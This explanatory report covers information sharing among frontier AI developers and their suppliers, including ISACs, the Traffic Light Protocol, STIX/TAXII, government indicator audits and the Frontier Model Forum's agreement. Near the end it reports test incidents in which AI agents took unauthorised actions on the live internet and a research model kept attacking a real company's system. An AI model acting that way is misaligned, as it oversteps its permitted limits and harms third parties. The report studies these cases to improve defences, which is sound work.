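# Information sharing among frontier AI developers and their cloud and chip suppliers

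## Who the parties are and what information sharing means

Frontier AI developers are the roughly ten companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the leading edge of capability. They compete hard, and most depend on the same few cloud providers and chip makers. Information sharing among these companies and their suppliers is the continuing, usually voluntary exchange of what each has learned about safety and security, such as an attack it has seen or a weakness in a product that others also use. Other industries have had standing bodies for this kind of exchange since about 2000. AI companies followed much later, when members of an industry forum signed a first agreement in March 2025.

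### The companies

Published lists of frontier developers differ in length. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), the graders credit five companies with fuller safety frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page lists six members (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI), but not xAI. Applicants to the Forum must show that they can develop or deploy frontier models at scale. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, from the evaluation group METR, counts twelve developers that have published a frontier safety policy, including smaller companies such as Magic, Naver, G42 and Cohere. This report uses "about ten" as a working figure, and its argument holds whether the true number is seven or twelve.

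A supplier is a company that provides developers with cloud computing, chips, data or software they cannot quickly replace. Cloud providers rent out data centres. Chip makers design accelerators, the processors that do the calculations for training and running AI models. OpenAI has large agreements with Oracle, Microsoft, Amazon and the specialist cloud company CoreWeave, according to an estimate by the brokerage Bernstein reported in the Chinese outlet DoNews (Yang, 2026). In November 2026 OpenAI added TensorWave, a smaller cloud company that will supply capacity built on AMD's chips (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*). Anthropic buys from Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Microsoft, SpaceXAI, Nscale and Lambda, according to the prospectus for its stock market listing (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*). It runs its models on Amazon's Trainium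 chips, Google's TPUs, and graphics processors from Nvidia and AMD.

Google, Microsoft and Amazon therefore both develop their own models and supply other developers. SpaceX does too. It owns xAI, as Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) noted, and rents computing to Anthropic, which names the subsidiary SpaceXAI as its supplier. OpenAI, a direct rival of Google in consumer chatbots, said in October 2026 that it plans to buy Google's chips, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

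Anthropic's suppliers Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia are also investors in the company, Fortune (2026) reported, and the three cloud companies are customers for its models too. *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (Forlini, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning to prospective shareholders that these ties are a risk, because its cloud suppliers may "gain insight" into its business and computing needs that "could inform their competitive strategies". The warning concerns ordinary commercial knowledge, but a supplier would learn a good deal more from a report of a security failure.

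Outsiders cannot easily identify all the relationships between developers and their suppliers. Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Adding it Up*, compared Anthropic's prospectus with its partners' securities filings for 2026 and found eighteen relationships, only four of which were named on both sides. Akamai disclosed its relationship with Anthropic, which has committed about $11.6 billion to it, but Anthropic's prospectus does not mention the relationship. A body that wanted to know which developers a supplier's failure would affect would have to ask its members, because it could not work this out from the prospectus alone.

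### The information-sharing centre

Organisations in a sector usually share this kind of information through an Information Sharing and Analysis Center (ISAC), a member body that collects threat information from them, analyses it and passes it on. The Center for Internet Security's *Election Security Spotlight — What Is an ISAC?* explains that ISACs are in the private sector, not the federal government, and that most of them deal with physical emergencies as well as computer attacks.

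The model comes from The White House's *Presidential Decision Directive/NSC-63* (1998), a memorandum that President Bill Clinton signed on 22 May that year. It covered critical infrastructure, the systems that the economy and government cannot run without, such as telecommunications, energy, banking, transport and water. Many of these systems had once been separate, but automation had linked them, so an equipment fault or an attack in one could now damage another. Because private owners ran much of this infrastructure, Clinton wanted their cooperation, preferably voluntary, and reserved regulation for cases where the market had materially failed.

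Clinton instructed officials to encourage the owners and operators to create a centre, and left its design to them. It would gather and analyse information about vulnerabilities, threats and intrusions, strip out sensitive details, and send the result to industry and to a new warning centre at the FBI. The FBI would also send information to companies, and companies could still go straight to the government. The suggested model was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, and the centre would have deep technical expertise but no role in regulation or policing. It would keep statistics and a historical library, and serve as a clearinghouse. That term now has a fairly exact meaning in security work: a central point that receives findings, removes duplicates, ranks them and coordinates the response.

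The 1998 directive describes a single centre, but industries each built their own. A telecommunications centre took on the role in early 2000, according to a fact sheet from NSTAC, the president's telecommunications security advisory committee. Nextgov's *IT firms join to share security information* (2001) reported that nineteen information technology companies formed the fourth centre in January 2001. Later that year the Congressional Research Service (2001) listed among the open issues whether private companies would be able and willing to share information with the government at all. The White House had expected this difficulty, and an annex to the directive ordered studies of legal liability, laws that prevented sharing, and ways to protect trade secrets, all of which remain problems for AI companies.

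The model still spread, and finance, health care, energy, aviation, retail and car making all have centres. The National Council of ISACs, a coordinating body formed in 2003, now comprises 28 organisations. The space and maritime sectors joined it in July 2020. One council member, the American Chemistry Council, represents more than 190 companies. In Europe, ENISA's *Information Sharing and Analysis Centers (ISACs)* describes support for similar bodies under NIS2, the European Union's main cybersecurity directive. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed an AI-ISAC for AI security threats.

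Growth on this scale is good evidence that companies find the centres worth joining, but weaker evidence that the centres prevent harm. The National Council of ISACs reports that many centres pass on useful information faster than their government partners do. However, the council exists to promote the centres, and speed is only part of what members need from a warning.

### Sharing, reporting and response

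People often use "information sharing", "incident reporting" and "incident response" interchangeably. The Frontier Model Forum set out to distinguish them in *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (May 2026), and the table follows its definitions.

| | Information sharing | Incident reporting | Incident response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Timing | Continuing; needs no triggering event | After a qualifying incident, within a set period | In real time, once someone has identified an incident |
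| Direction | Among all the participants | One way, usually from a company to an authority | Depends on the incident |
| Purpose | Collective learning and prevention | Awareness and oversight | Containing the damage and repairing it |
| Participants | Companies, researchers, governments | The reporting company and a regulator or oversight body | The affected company's own teams and other affected parties |

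To illustrate the differences, suppose that a widely used AI accelerator fails to clear part of its memory between one customer's job and the next. A program written to exploit this flaw can read the leftover data, including parts of a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Three developers, Alder, Birch and Cedar, rent machines with this chip from different cloud providers.

Alder finds the flaw first. During a routine test, its engineers see fragments of a stranger's data in their own job and delete them. This is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not. No rule requires Alder to tell anyone, but it warns the other developers, the chip maker and the clouds through a standing channel. The warning prompts Birch to search its machines, where it finds an unfamiliar program that reads leftover memory. Birch circulates the program's file fingerprint and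 the internet address it was sending data to. Both are threat indicators, technical signs of an attack that others can search for. Alder's warning and Birch's indicators are both examples of information sharing, which has already run in several directions.

Cedar searches for the fingerprint and gets a match. An intruder has copied part of an unreleased model. If the law treats the theft of model weights as a reportable incident, Cedar must send a formal notice to the designated authority before a deadline, which is called incident reporting. The notice goes one way, and its purpose is to inform the authority, whether or not Cedar's rivals learn anything from it. The notice will matter more if the stolen model has a capability of concern, meaning an ability that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because the thief may be able to use it without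 Cedar's safeguards.

Meanwhile, incident response has begun, probably before anyone at Cedar has drafted the notice. Cedar's security team takes the affected machines out of service and cancels stolen passwords, the cloud provider preserves evidence, and the chip maker works on a fix. The Forum expects the affected developer to lead this work and, in serious cases, to bring in outside lawyers, forensic specialists or government agencies. It also warns against reporting deadlines that assume a company already knows the root cause. In the first days, Cedar would know that data had left but perhaps little else.

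Voluntary sharing and mandatory reporting can conflict. If Alder's warning to its peers could trigger a legal duty to report, its lawyers might advise silence. The Forum therefore wants sharing channels that do not trigger reporting obligations by accident, and it assigns near misses to voluntary channels. It also argues that very broad reporting rules would bury serious cases under trivial ones. These points are sensible, but the Forum has an interest in the outcome. The Frontier Model Forum's *Annual Report FY24 FY25* (2025) describes the organization as an industry-supported non-profit, and its members are among the companies that reporting duties would bind. The invented case shows the drawback of the narrow rule. If Alder had kept quiet, it would have broken no law, and the authority would have heard about the flaw only after Cedar had lost part of a model.

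Cedar also could not meet its legal duty by telling the Forum. The Forum stated that it is not involved in mandatory incident reporting, in slides for a workshop at NIST, the US standards agency (*Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks*, 2026). Older bodies use the term more loosely. The National Council of ISACs says most of its member centres have round-the-clock "incident reporting capabilities", a phrase that seems to cover notices a centre receives from its own members. In this report, incident reporting always means formal notice to an authority.

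### Ten firms and the same suppliers

If the only safe response to the flaw is to switch the chips off until a fix arrives, Alder, Birch and Cedar all lose computing power in the same week, even though they chose different cloud providers. This is a common-cause failure, in which one fault disables several organisations at once because they depend on the same thing. A developer can limit the disruption by spreading its work across different chips and clouds, and Forlini reported that Anthropic built software to do this. A flaw in one chip family then need not stop all of the developer's work. But moving work to other chips helps only if those chips have spare capacity, and rivals hit by the same flaw would be looking for it too.

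It is unclear whether a sharing centre designed for hundreds of firms with varied suppliers would work for about ten firms with the same suppliers. Small numbers alone do not rule it out, since the information technology centre began with nineteen companies, but they limit what a centre can offer. Ten firms generate few reports from which to build statistics, and removing a company's name from a report hides little when readers can guess it.

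Shared suppliers make information sharing harder. Clinton's officials worried mainly about interdependence between sectors, such as a power failure that cuts off telephone service. Frontier developers are interdependent within their own group because they share chip and cloud suppliers. A warning about a shared chip or cloud is more useful to them because the problem may affect nearly all of them at once, but it is also more awkward to send. In the invented case, Alder needs help from a chip maker that may own some of its shares and from a cloud provider that may be training a competing model.

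## How an information-sharing centre handles a report

Banks compete with one another and share many vendors, as AI developers do, and they already exchange warnings through the Financial Services Information Sharing and Analysis Center (FS-ISAC). FS-ISAC's *Operating Rules* set out how the centre turns a member's report into an alert. Evidence on how well such sharing works is mixed, and comes mainly from audits of a US government programme and studies of commercial and volunteer networks.

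### From submission to alert

Suppose staff at a bank receive an email that appears to come from a payment processor. Its attachment installs a program that steals passwords. The bank's security team removes the program and notes the file's fingerprint, the sender's address and the internet address the program was sending the passwords to. FS-ISAC's members submit reports voluntarily, so the bank does not have to share these details with it.

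If the bank decides to share, it can enter a report in SHARE, the centre's threat intelligence platform, write to a members' email list, or contact the centre's analysts directly. FS-ISAC wants reports of things that have happened to the member, to another financial firm, or to a supplier that the member or the sector depends on. A news story found online belongs in CONNECT, the members' chat platform, unless the bank can tie it to events on its own systems. Members may also submit unpublished vulnerabilities and lessons from past incidents, so they can report near misses too.

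Software then confirms who sent the report and extracts the indicators. It compares them with earlier reports and outside databases and adds what it finds, a step known as enrichment. The bank may have seen only one email, but enrichment could show that another member reported the same server two weeks earlier. Enrichment also helps catch errors, because an address with a history of attacks is probably malicious. It helps less with a new attack, which has no history. An analyst then assesses the submission and prepares the alert.

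FS-ISAC leaves the bank's name off the alert unless the bank explicitly agrees to be named. It shares a member's information with government partners only with that member's permission, and also without the name. REN-ISAC (2023), which serves research and education networks, similarly requires members to remove the names of colleagues and mailing lists before passing anything on. FS-ISAC's *CERES Operating Rules*, which govern a separate forum for central banks and regulators, link anonymity to members' confidence that a submission "will pose no competitive threat".

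### The Traffic Light Protocol

Every report in FS-ISAC's system carries a Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) label, which sets how far recipients may share it. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, publishes the general standard, *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP)*. FS-ISAC's *Traffic Light Protocol (TLP) Designations* differs from it in a few places.

| Label | Who may see it under FIRST's standard | Who may see it under FS-ISAC's version |
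|---|---|---|
| RED | The individual recipients only; at a meeting, the people present | The audience that the source specifies |
| AMBER | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation and among its clients | Staff who need to know, and service providers with a contractual duty of confidentiality |
| AMBER+STRICT | People who need to know in the recipient's organisation only | No such label |
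| GREEN | The recipient's wider community, but not through public channels | Other members, trusted government and infrastructure organisations, and contracted service providers, but not through public channels |
| CLEAR (FS-ISAC still uses the name WHITE) | Anyone | Anyone |

If the bank forgets to choose a label, FS-ISAC treats the report as AMBER. Under FIRST's standard, a source may add further restrictions, and a recipient must ask the source before sharing the information more widely than the label allows. The labels depend on recipients honouring them. TLP is not a formal classification scheme and contains no encryption rules, although FS-ISAC adds its own requirements for storing and destroying labelled material. Former FS-ISAC members must still respect the RED and AMBER limits.

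The two versions of AMBER differ in whom they let a recipient warn. FIRST's version allows it to warn its clients, meaning those who receive cybersecurity services from it, while FS-ISAC's allows it to warn its service providers. In the invented case of the faulty accelerator, suppose Alder had labelled its warning AMBER. Under FIRST's wording, Birch would have to ask Alder before showing the warning to its own cloud provider. Under FS-ISAC's wording, Birch could show it without asking, provided its contract with the provider protected confidential information. A centre for AI developers would have to choose between these rules knowing that some cloud providers train competing models.

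### Records that machines can read

An alert written for people is too slow for some purposes. A bank that wants its firewall to block a malicious server at once needs the server's address in a form that software can use. This information is usually written in STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression), a common format for describing threats, and sent through TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information). The standards body OASIS (2021) approved version 2.1 of both in June 2021. Work on the two standards began with specifications from the US Department of Homeland Security.

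OASIS illustrates the contents of a STIX record with the example of a company that has found the ransomware CryptoLocker on its network. The company writes an indicator with a unique identifier, the times it was created and last changed, a short name, and the date from which it is valid. The indicator also holds a pattern that a computer can use to look for any file with a particular fingerprint. A separate entry describes CryptoLocker and classes it as ransomware. The company links the two with an "indicates" relationship, so that anyone who finds the file will know what it is. It then publishes all of this as one bundle on a TAXII server.

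A second company's software downloads the bundle, searches the company's network and finds a match. The company can then publish a "sighting", a short record that points back to the original indicator. The first company learns that the ransomware has spread, and everyone else learns that the indicator finds real infections. The format uses sightings for feedback, but they work only if recipients take the trouble to send them.

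TAXII defines how these downloads happen. According to OASIS's *Introduction to TAXII*, a server holds collections of records, and a member's software requests them over HTTPS, the encrypted protocol that websites use. The designers also planned channels that would push new records to subscribers, but version 2.1 does not specify how they work, so members' software has to keep checking for updates. A centre can use STIX or TAXII without the other. FS-ISAC offers its feed through TAXII and through MISP, an open-source sharing platform. It closes feed accounts unused for 90 days, which suggests that some members sign up but never collect the data.

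Birch's file fingerprint would fit easily into a STIX record. Alder's original warning would be harder to use in this form. STIX can describe vulnerabilities, but a firewall cannot search for a chip that fails to clear its memory, so an engineer at each company would have to read the warning and decide what to do.

### Alerts, calls and exercises

FS-ISAC sends alerts to groups organised by membership tier, region or shared interest. Its analysts also write longer reports on single techniques or broad trends. American banks and credit unions with assets under $1 billion can choose to receive only critical notices. Most members can join a twice-monthly call for their region (the Americas, Asia-Pacific, or Europe, the Middle East and Africa), where staff and outside speakers brief them on current threats. FS-ISAC arranges extra calls on single issues, and crisis calls during serious incidents.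 Some centres also run exercises in which members rehearse their response to an invented incident. Health-ISAC, the health sector's centre, held a series of these in 2025.

The best evidence on which of these outputs people value comes from buyers of commercial services. *A different cup of TI?* (Bouwman, Griffioen and colleagues, 2020) reports interviews with 14 security professionals whose organisations paid for threat intelligence. All 14 valued context, meaning information that helps them understand and explain an event. Half mentioned timeliness, and half wanted enough detail to act on. The interviewees worried more about wasting their analysts' time than about missing threats. One bank analyst received so many emails from a trusted community that the team tended to ignore them, but the team would probably look into a message from another source that wrote only twice a year.

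The interviewees had mixed views of information from peers. The head of an oil and gas company's threat intelligence team quite often heard about threats from others in the sector before paid providers reported them. But an analyst at a bank said that busy colleagues at other organisations usually sent bare indicators or a short write-up, whereas a vendor's report was more polished. There were only 14 interviewees, 11 of whom worked in the Netherlands.

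Brown (2026) takes a similar view in *As the Frontier Scales, Shared Intelligence Matters More*. Brown works for Trinity Cyber, a security company that contributes several thousand indicators a week to the Cyber Threat Alliance, a sharing group for security vendors. Brown thinks the "real value" comes when another team connects a finding to its own observations. The alliance therefore also lets members read one another's research before publication. Brown was writing on the alliance's website, so the praise for the scheme is unsurprising, but a company that contributes so many indicators has little reason to play them down. Feeds of indicators help to block attacks that someone has already identified. For less familiar attacks, an analyst's report or a call is likely to be more useful, and ten developers could easily arrange a call.

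### Coverage and delay

Researchers have mostly studied feeds, since indicators are easy to count. In *Reading the Tea Leaves*, Li, Dunn and colleagues analysed 47 feeds of suspicious internet addresses and eight feeds of file fingerprints, collected mainly between December 2017 and July 2018. Some feeds were public, and others came from a paid service or from Facebook's ThreatExchange, a closed community of hundreds of organisations. The researchers grouped the address feeds by type of threat and calculated the share of addresses in each group that appeared in only one feed. This share was 73% for computers that scan the internet for weaknesses, 88% for those that try to guess passwords, and over 97% for the remaining categories, which included malware and spam.

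Overlap may be low because each feed covers a different part of the internet, which would make combining them very useful, or because each misses most of the threats it is supposed to cover. Bouwman and colleagues partly separated these explanations by comparing two leading vendors that both claimed to track the same 22 groups of attackers. Only 2.5% to 4.0% of the indicators for those groups, depending on the type of indicator, appeared in both vendors' data. Different interests cannot easily explain so little overlap, so each vendor was probably missing a great deal. When both vendors listed an indicator, one listed it on average more than a month after the other, but this result is based on only 44 indicators.

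The feeds also contained mistakes. Li and colleagues found that 21 of the 47 address feeds included addresses belonging to popular websites. A company that automatically blocked everything on such a feed would cut its staff off from legitimate services. A centre therefore has good reason to check what it passes on, but checking takes time and can remove entries that should have been kept.

Later studies have also found long delays. *Investigating the Temporal Dynamics of Cyber Threat Intelligence* (Kodituwakku, Xu and colleagues, 2024) followed six critical software flaws through 16 providers. The first indicators appeared between two and twelve days after disclosure for five of the flaws, and after 30 days for the sixth, which was in the file-transfer program MOVEit. Five days later, the providers had published 98% of the 149 addresses they eventually connected with the MOVEit flaw. Some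 of these addresses may already have been in the feeds without any mention of MOVEit, so customers were not necessarily unprotected for the whole month. *Can IOCs Impose Cost?* (Bouwman, Ethembabaoglu and colleagues, 2025) found that one provider published indicators 30 days after the attackers' activity peaked. Indicators that arrive a month late will seldom prevent a break-in, though they may help a company discover an old one.

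### Few contributors and strict checks

Some of the delay arises because companies learn things and do not pass them on. Galloway, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *Actively Understanding the Dynamics and Risks of the Threat Intelligence Ecosystem*, traced how information moves between security vendors. They submitted program files containing distinctive network addresses, then watched for those addresses to turn up elsewhere. The files were harmless but looked suspicious, according to SC Media, and went to 30 vendors. About 20 vendors ran the files to see what they did, but only about five shared the results. A few vendors did most of the sharing, and they took hours or days to pass information on. Once information did spread, it almost always led someone to disrupt the threat. This is encouraging for information sharing, and it means that the vendors who kept their results to themselves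 were withholding something useful.

Strict checking can block new information too. *Helping hands* (Bouwman, Le Pochat and colleagues, 2022) studied the COVID-19 Cyber Threat Coalition, a volunteer group with more than 4,000 members that published a list of malicious websites. The coalition automatically checked each site that members submitted against VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many security products, before adding it to the list. This kept false alarms low, but many submissions failed the check, and the coalition mostly republished industry sources. Only 1.4% to 3.6% of the list was related to COVID-19.

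Existing detection systems had already detected only 25.1% of the COVID-19 websites when the coalition listed them, compared with 58.4% of the whole list. The coalition added most where its members had specialist knowledge, but its own filter was excluding much of that knowledge. A centre for AI developers would face a severe form of this problem, because an attack on model weights or on a training cluster may resemble nothing in a commercial database. A person with the right expertise would have to judge the report.

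### The US government's indicator programme

Automated Indicator Sharing (AIS) is the largest test of machine-to-machine sharing for which audits have been published. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, created it in 2016. Companies, federal agencies, foreign partners and sharing centres can join for free and exchange indicators in real time. The department's inspector general has audited it repeatedly.

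DHS Office of Inspector General (2020) reported that CISA had increased both the number of participants and the volume of indicators, but recommended that it improve the quality of the information shared. Defense One's *CISA's Cyber Info-Sharing Program Didn't Always Deliver, Watchdog Says* (2022) covered an audit that found indicators still often lacked the information participants needed. Inside Cybersecurity's *DHS Inspector General cites unresolved problems in info-sharing system* quotes the auditors' judgment that the quality was "not always adequate to identify and mitigate cyber threats".

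FedScoop's *CISA’s outreach issues hinder threat-sharing service, watchdog says* reported that the number of shared indicators fell by 93% over two years after 2020. CISA attributed the fall partly to the departure of one federal partner, which had supplied about nine million indicators. The yearly figures come from the DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025).

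| Year | Participants | Indicators and defensive measures shared |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 304 | 12.0 million |
| 2021 | 150 | 9.9 million |
| 2022 | 135 | 0.8 million |
| 2023 | 88 | 1.1 million |
| 2024 | 105 | 10.3 million |

The recovery in 2024 was much weaker than it looks. A single cybersecurity platform joined in March of that year and supplied 89% of the indicators in the public collection, which is open to all participants, and 83% of those in the federal collection. Each share is about 4.4 million indicators, so the total almost certainly counts the same ones twice. Without that platform, the public collection would have held about 545,000 indicators, compared with about 514,000 the year before.

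Volume is also a poor guide to usefulness. Recipients told CISA that they could handle the number of indicators but struggled to pick out those relevant to their own sector. CISA now attaches an opinion score to each indicator so that recipients can filter out doubtful ones. The 2025 auditors found that a sample of 34 indicators from 2023 and 2024 was timely and adequate, and the participants they interviewed found the service useful. But only 10 of the 135 participants they approached gave feedback, and those who valued AIS were probably more likely to answer. CISA officials acknowledged that the system does not record whether anyone uses the indicators, so nobody can tell from its data how many attacks it has stopped in almost a decade.

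AIS costs about $1 million a month to run. Divided among 105 participants, that is roughly $114,000 each per year, which is within the range that leading commercial vendors charged in 2020, according to Bouwman and colleagues. This figure somewhat overstates the cost per recipient, because some participants are sharing centres that pass the data on to their own members. The law behind the programme was due to expire on 30 September 2025. CISA told the auditors that it had no immediate plans to close AIS, and promised to finish weighing the costs and benefits by the end of June 2026.

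### Dependence on one funder

AIS relies on one agency for its money, and a sharing centre can be just as dependent on a single funder. The Multi-State Information Sharing and Analysis Center (MS-ISAC), which serves state, local, tribal and territorial governments in the United States, used federal money to offer free membership for years. That support ended in September 2025, and MS-ISAC began to charge its members. It has survived, but fees are hardest on small towns and school districts, which have the fewest security staff and probably need the warnings most. When they leave, the centre also loses their reports of attacks. Frontier developers could pay for a centre far more easily than towns can, but their centre would have so few members that losing one large contributor would seriously reduce both its budget and its information.

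### Centres and AI in 2026

AI could help a centre with its slowest work, such as merging duplicate reports, but the centres have so far been cautious. According to Health-ISAC's *ISACs confront AI’s promise and peril for threat intelligence-sharing*, the health centre is looking into whether AI can speed up its alerts and its collection of public information for daily reports. The National Council of ISACs was considering a working group on responsible use of AI. Representatives of three sectors stressed that any use of AI must preserve members' trust. A member that sends in a confidential report will want to know whether an outside company's model will process it.

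The Center for Internet Security (2026), which runs MS-ISAC, announced a pilot with OpenAI on 3 September. MS-ISAC's state and local members will use OpenAI's technology to find weaknesses in their systems, confirm that they are real and decide which to fix first. The partners plan to publish guidance and lessons from the pilot. The pilot makes OpenAI, a frontier developer, a supplier to MS-ISAC's members, so MS-ISAC would have to warn them about its own partner if OpenAI's technology turned out to have a serious flaw.

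## What frontier developers exchange with one another

The AI-ISAC that the US government proposed in July 2025 still had no launch date in February 2026, according to *The American AI Sector Bands Together To Stop Chinese Theft* (2026), a brief from FDD, a national security research institute in Washington. By then, six frontier developers had been exchanging warnings for almost a year under a voluntary agreement run by the Frontier Model Forum. The Forum has published little about the results. There is better evidence of how rivals warn each other from the summer of 2026, when several developers disclosed that their models had attacked real organisations during tests.

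### The agreement of March 2025

The companies that launched the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023 asked it to build channels for sharing information about AI safety. The Forum began with small trials. After Anthropic published several jailbreaks, which are inputs that get a model to do things its safeguards should prevent, and OpenAI published reports on malicious activity, the Forum helped alert researchers at other member firms, according to its *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement*. Over about a year, the Forum also worked with the firms' experts and lawyers to define what they could share, and all the members then signed an information-sharing agreement.

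The signatories are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee in June 2026 that the Forum still had these six members and that all of them were party to the agreement (Meserole 2026, *The AI Security Landscape*). xAI is the most notable American developer outside the Forum. Cohere, Magic, Naver, G42 and Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are also outside it. The Forum has not published a separate rule to keep what Amazon, Google and Microsoft learn away from their cloud businesses.

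The agreement covers three categories of information:

- **Vulnerabilities** are weaknesses that could compromise a model's safety, security or intended function. Jailbreaks belong here, as does data poisoning, the planting of harmful material in a model's training data.
- **Threats** are attempts to gain access to a model or manipulate it without permission. This category includes information about attackers and the threat indicators that an ordinary ISAC handles.
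- **Capabilities of concern** include help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, and model autonomy, meaning a model's ability to act on its own.

The Forum describes the agreement as covering matters unique to frontier AI, so it may not cover some useful warnings. In the invented case of the faulty accelerator, the fingerprint that Birch found is clearly information about a threat, since someone was using the program to steal model weights. It is less clear whether Alder's original warning qualifies, because the chip's flaw endangers a hospital's data as well as a developer's. Even if it did, Alder could share it under the agreement only with the other members, and would have to tell the chip maker some other way.

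The agreement also restricts what recipients may do with the information. The Frontier Model Forum lists nine permitted uses.

| Permitted use | What the recipient may do |
|---|---|
| Threat detection and security | Improve its detection of attacks and build profiles of attackers |
| Safe development of models | Adjust its training to close known safety gaps, including by generating training data |
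| Incident response | Plan procedures and countermeasures in advance |
| Model evaluations | Design safety tests, including exercises in which testers play the attacker |
| Safeguards | Strengthen its defences against known attack methods |
| Safety research | Study AI safety and support independent evaluations |
| Safety guidance | Write internal policies and compliance procedures |
| Monitoring and detection | Look for odd behaviour, unauthorised access or misuse |
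| Vulnerability assessments | Find and fix weaknesses in its own systems |

All nine serve safety or security, so a company is not allowed to use a rival's warning to plan a product. This rule is easy to follow for a malicious internet address, which has no commercial use, but much harder for a capability of concern. A company that learns what a rival's unreleased model can do also learns that the capability is achievable and roughly how far behind it is, and its staff cannot forget this when they next discuss research priorities. Training data that closes a safety gap may also make a model more attractive to customers.

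The Forum reduces this risk by bringing together the teams that work directly on these dangers, whose members presumably do not set prices or choose products. It has not explained how it checks that recipients use the information only as permitted, or what happens to a company that does not.

### Results of the first year

The Frontier Model Forum's February 2026 *Progress Update* reported that members had shared information in the agreed categories, including security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. A developer can easily use a collection of jailbreaks by trying each one on its own model and strengthening the safeguards that fail.

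The Forum also used the agreement to develop guidance and test datasets for dual-use prompts, which are requests that could come from a legitimate researcher or someone planning an attack. Developers face similar biological and cyber questions and have to decide how fully a model should answer them. In May 2026 the Forum said the shared information had led to "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms".

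The Frontier Model Forum's standing page on its information-sharing scheme, *FMF Information Sharing*, lists three publications: the announcement, the February update and the May brief. None of them gives the number of reports, the time a warning took to reach other members, or an example of an attack that a warning prevented. The Forum has good reasons to keep the contents of reports secret, and with only six members, a count for each company would show which ones were struggling. But publishing a yearly total and a typical delay would reveal almost nothing sensitive.

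Yearly counts for the US government's indicator programme revealed that it depended on a single contributor. Without similar figures for the Forum, outsiders cannot tell whether one member supplies nearly everything that the six companies share. For now, the published evidence supports only the conclusion that rivals have exchanged sensitive information under the agreement and have not withdrawn from it.

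In February 2026 the Forum said it intended to try sharing information with non-members, starting with other frontier developers. It was still working on this in May. The delay matters because an attacker who cannot get past one company's safeguards can try another company's model.

### How this differs from a threat indicator

A company that receives a threat indicator can search for it and quickly learn whether it is present. If the problem is a flaw in ordinary software, the vendor can usually issue a patch, and the warning becomes less useful to attackers as customers install it. For information about the behaviour of AI models, there is often neither a quick check nor a patch.

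Developers that exchange descriptions of jailbreaks may have to keep them confidential for much longer than they would an ordinary software flaw, because there may be no patch. *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing* (Muncaster, 2026) quotes Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs making a similar point about models that use access they should not have had: "there's no patch to issue and no vulnerability identifier to publish". A developer can train a model to resist a jailbreak, or filter its inputs, but cannot be sure that a reworded version will fail. The description therefore stays dangerous after every recipient has acted on it.

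A failure may also not recur when another developer repeats the test. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models, found that AI agents had taken unauthorised action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs, according to its *Incident Report* (2026). An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task in many steps. If each run had the same independent chance of going wrong, a rival developer repeating the test would need about 35 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour even once. This is only a rough guide because the real chance varied between models, but a company that ran the test two or three times and saw nothing would have learned very little.

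Experiments by Anthropic (2026) show that a warning based on a single run can also make a model look safer than it is. In one incident, an internal research model was attacking a real company's system and stopped after identifying the target as real. When the researchers later restarted the model from various points in the record of that run, it continued the attack in most of the attempts. To be useful, a report of this kind needs the number of runs, the failure rate, and the test conditions, including which safeguards the testers had switched off.

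A developer's explanation of an incident can also change. In July 2026 Anthropic attributed its incidents mainly to faulty test setups, because the models had repeatedly stated that they were in a simulation. By September it had concluded that the models had been reckless and had reasoned in a biased way, disregarding strong evidence that the internet was real. A rival that acted only on the first explanation would have checked its network connections but not changed its training. Members of a sharing scheme therefore need a way to correct their earlier warnings.

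Finally, the description may itself be dangerous. A file fingerprint does not help an attacker, but a detailed account of how a model assisted with a biological weapon could give a reader much of the same help. The sender can remove the details, but the recipient may then be unable to tell whether its own model has the same ability. Developers can instead share a test, such as the Forum's datasets for dual-use prompts, which each company can run on its own model without learning exactly what a rival's model did. The test questions may still need protection, and the Forum considers some of its material too sensitive for public release.

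Krell expects near misses, such as an agent that probes a boundary and fails, to be the most valuable findings to share, because companies rarely publish them. Krell made this point in support of SAFE, a proposed exchange for such findings, but it also applies to the Forum, since companies have much less incentive to write up a failed attempt than to investigate a break-in.

### Sharing about distillation

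Distillation means training a "student" model on the outputs of a more capable "teacher". It has many legitimate uses, and developers often use it to make smaller versions of their own models. The dispute is over companies that collect a rival's outputs on an industrial scale and against its terms of service.

On 6 April 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google's parent Alphabet announced plans to share information about Chinese distillation through the Forum, FDD reported. They planned to detect it jointly and report on it publicly. OpenAI and Microsoft had accused DeepSeek of stealing from ChatGPT shortly after DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies in February 2026.

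Meserole argued in the June testimony that distillation is a safety risk because it transfers the teacher model's capabilities but not its safeguards. A student model may therefore help with a cyberattack that the teacher would have refused to support. If the student's developer releases it openly, criminals can use it without any provider interrupting them. Meserole also warned that foreign rivals could use distillation to speed up their AI development, and that attackers linked to their governments could use the results against the United States.

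Developers have an equally clear commercial reason to share this information. Many leading Chinese models are free or cheaper than American ones, and FDD, which favours the sharing, described distillation as both a significant business risk and theft of intellectual property. Losing customers to a cheap copy reduces a developer's revenue whether or not the copy is dangerous.

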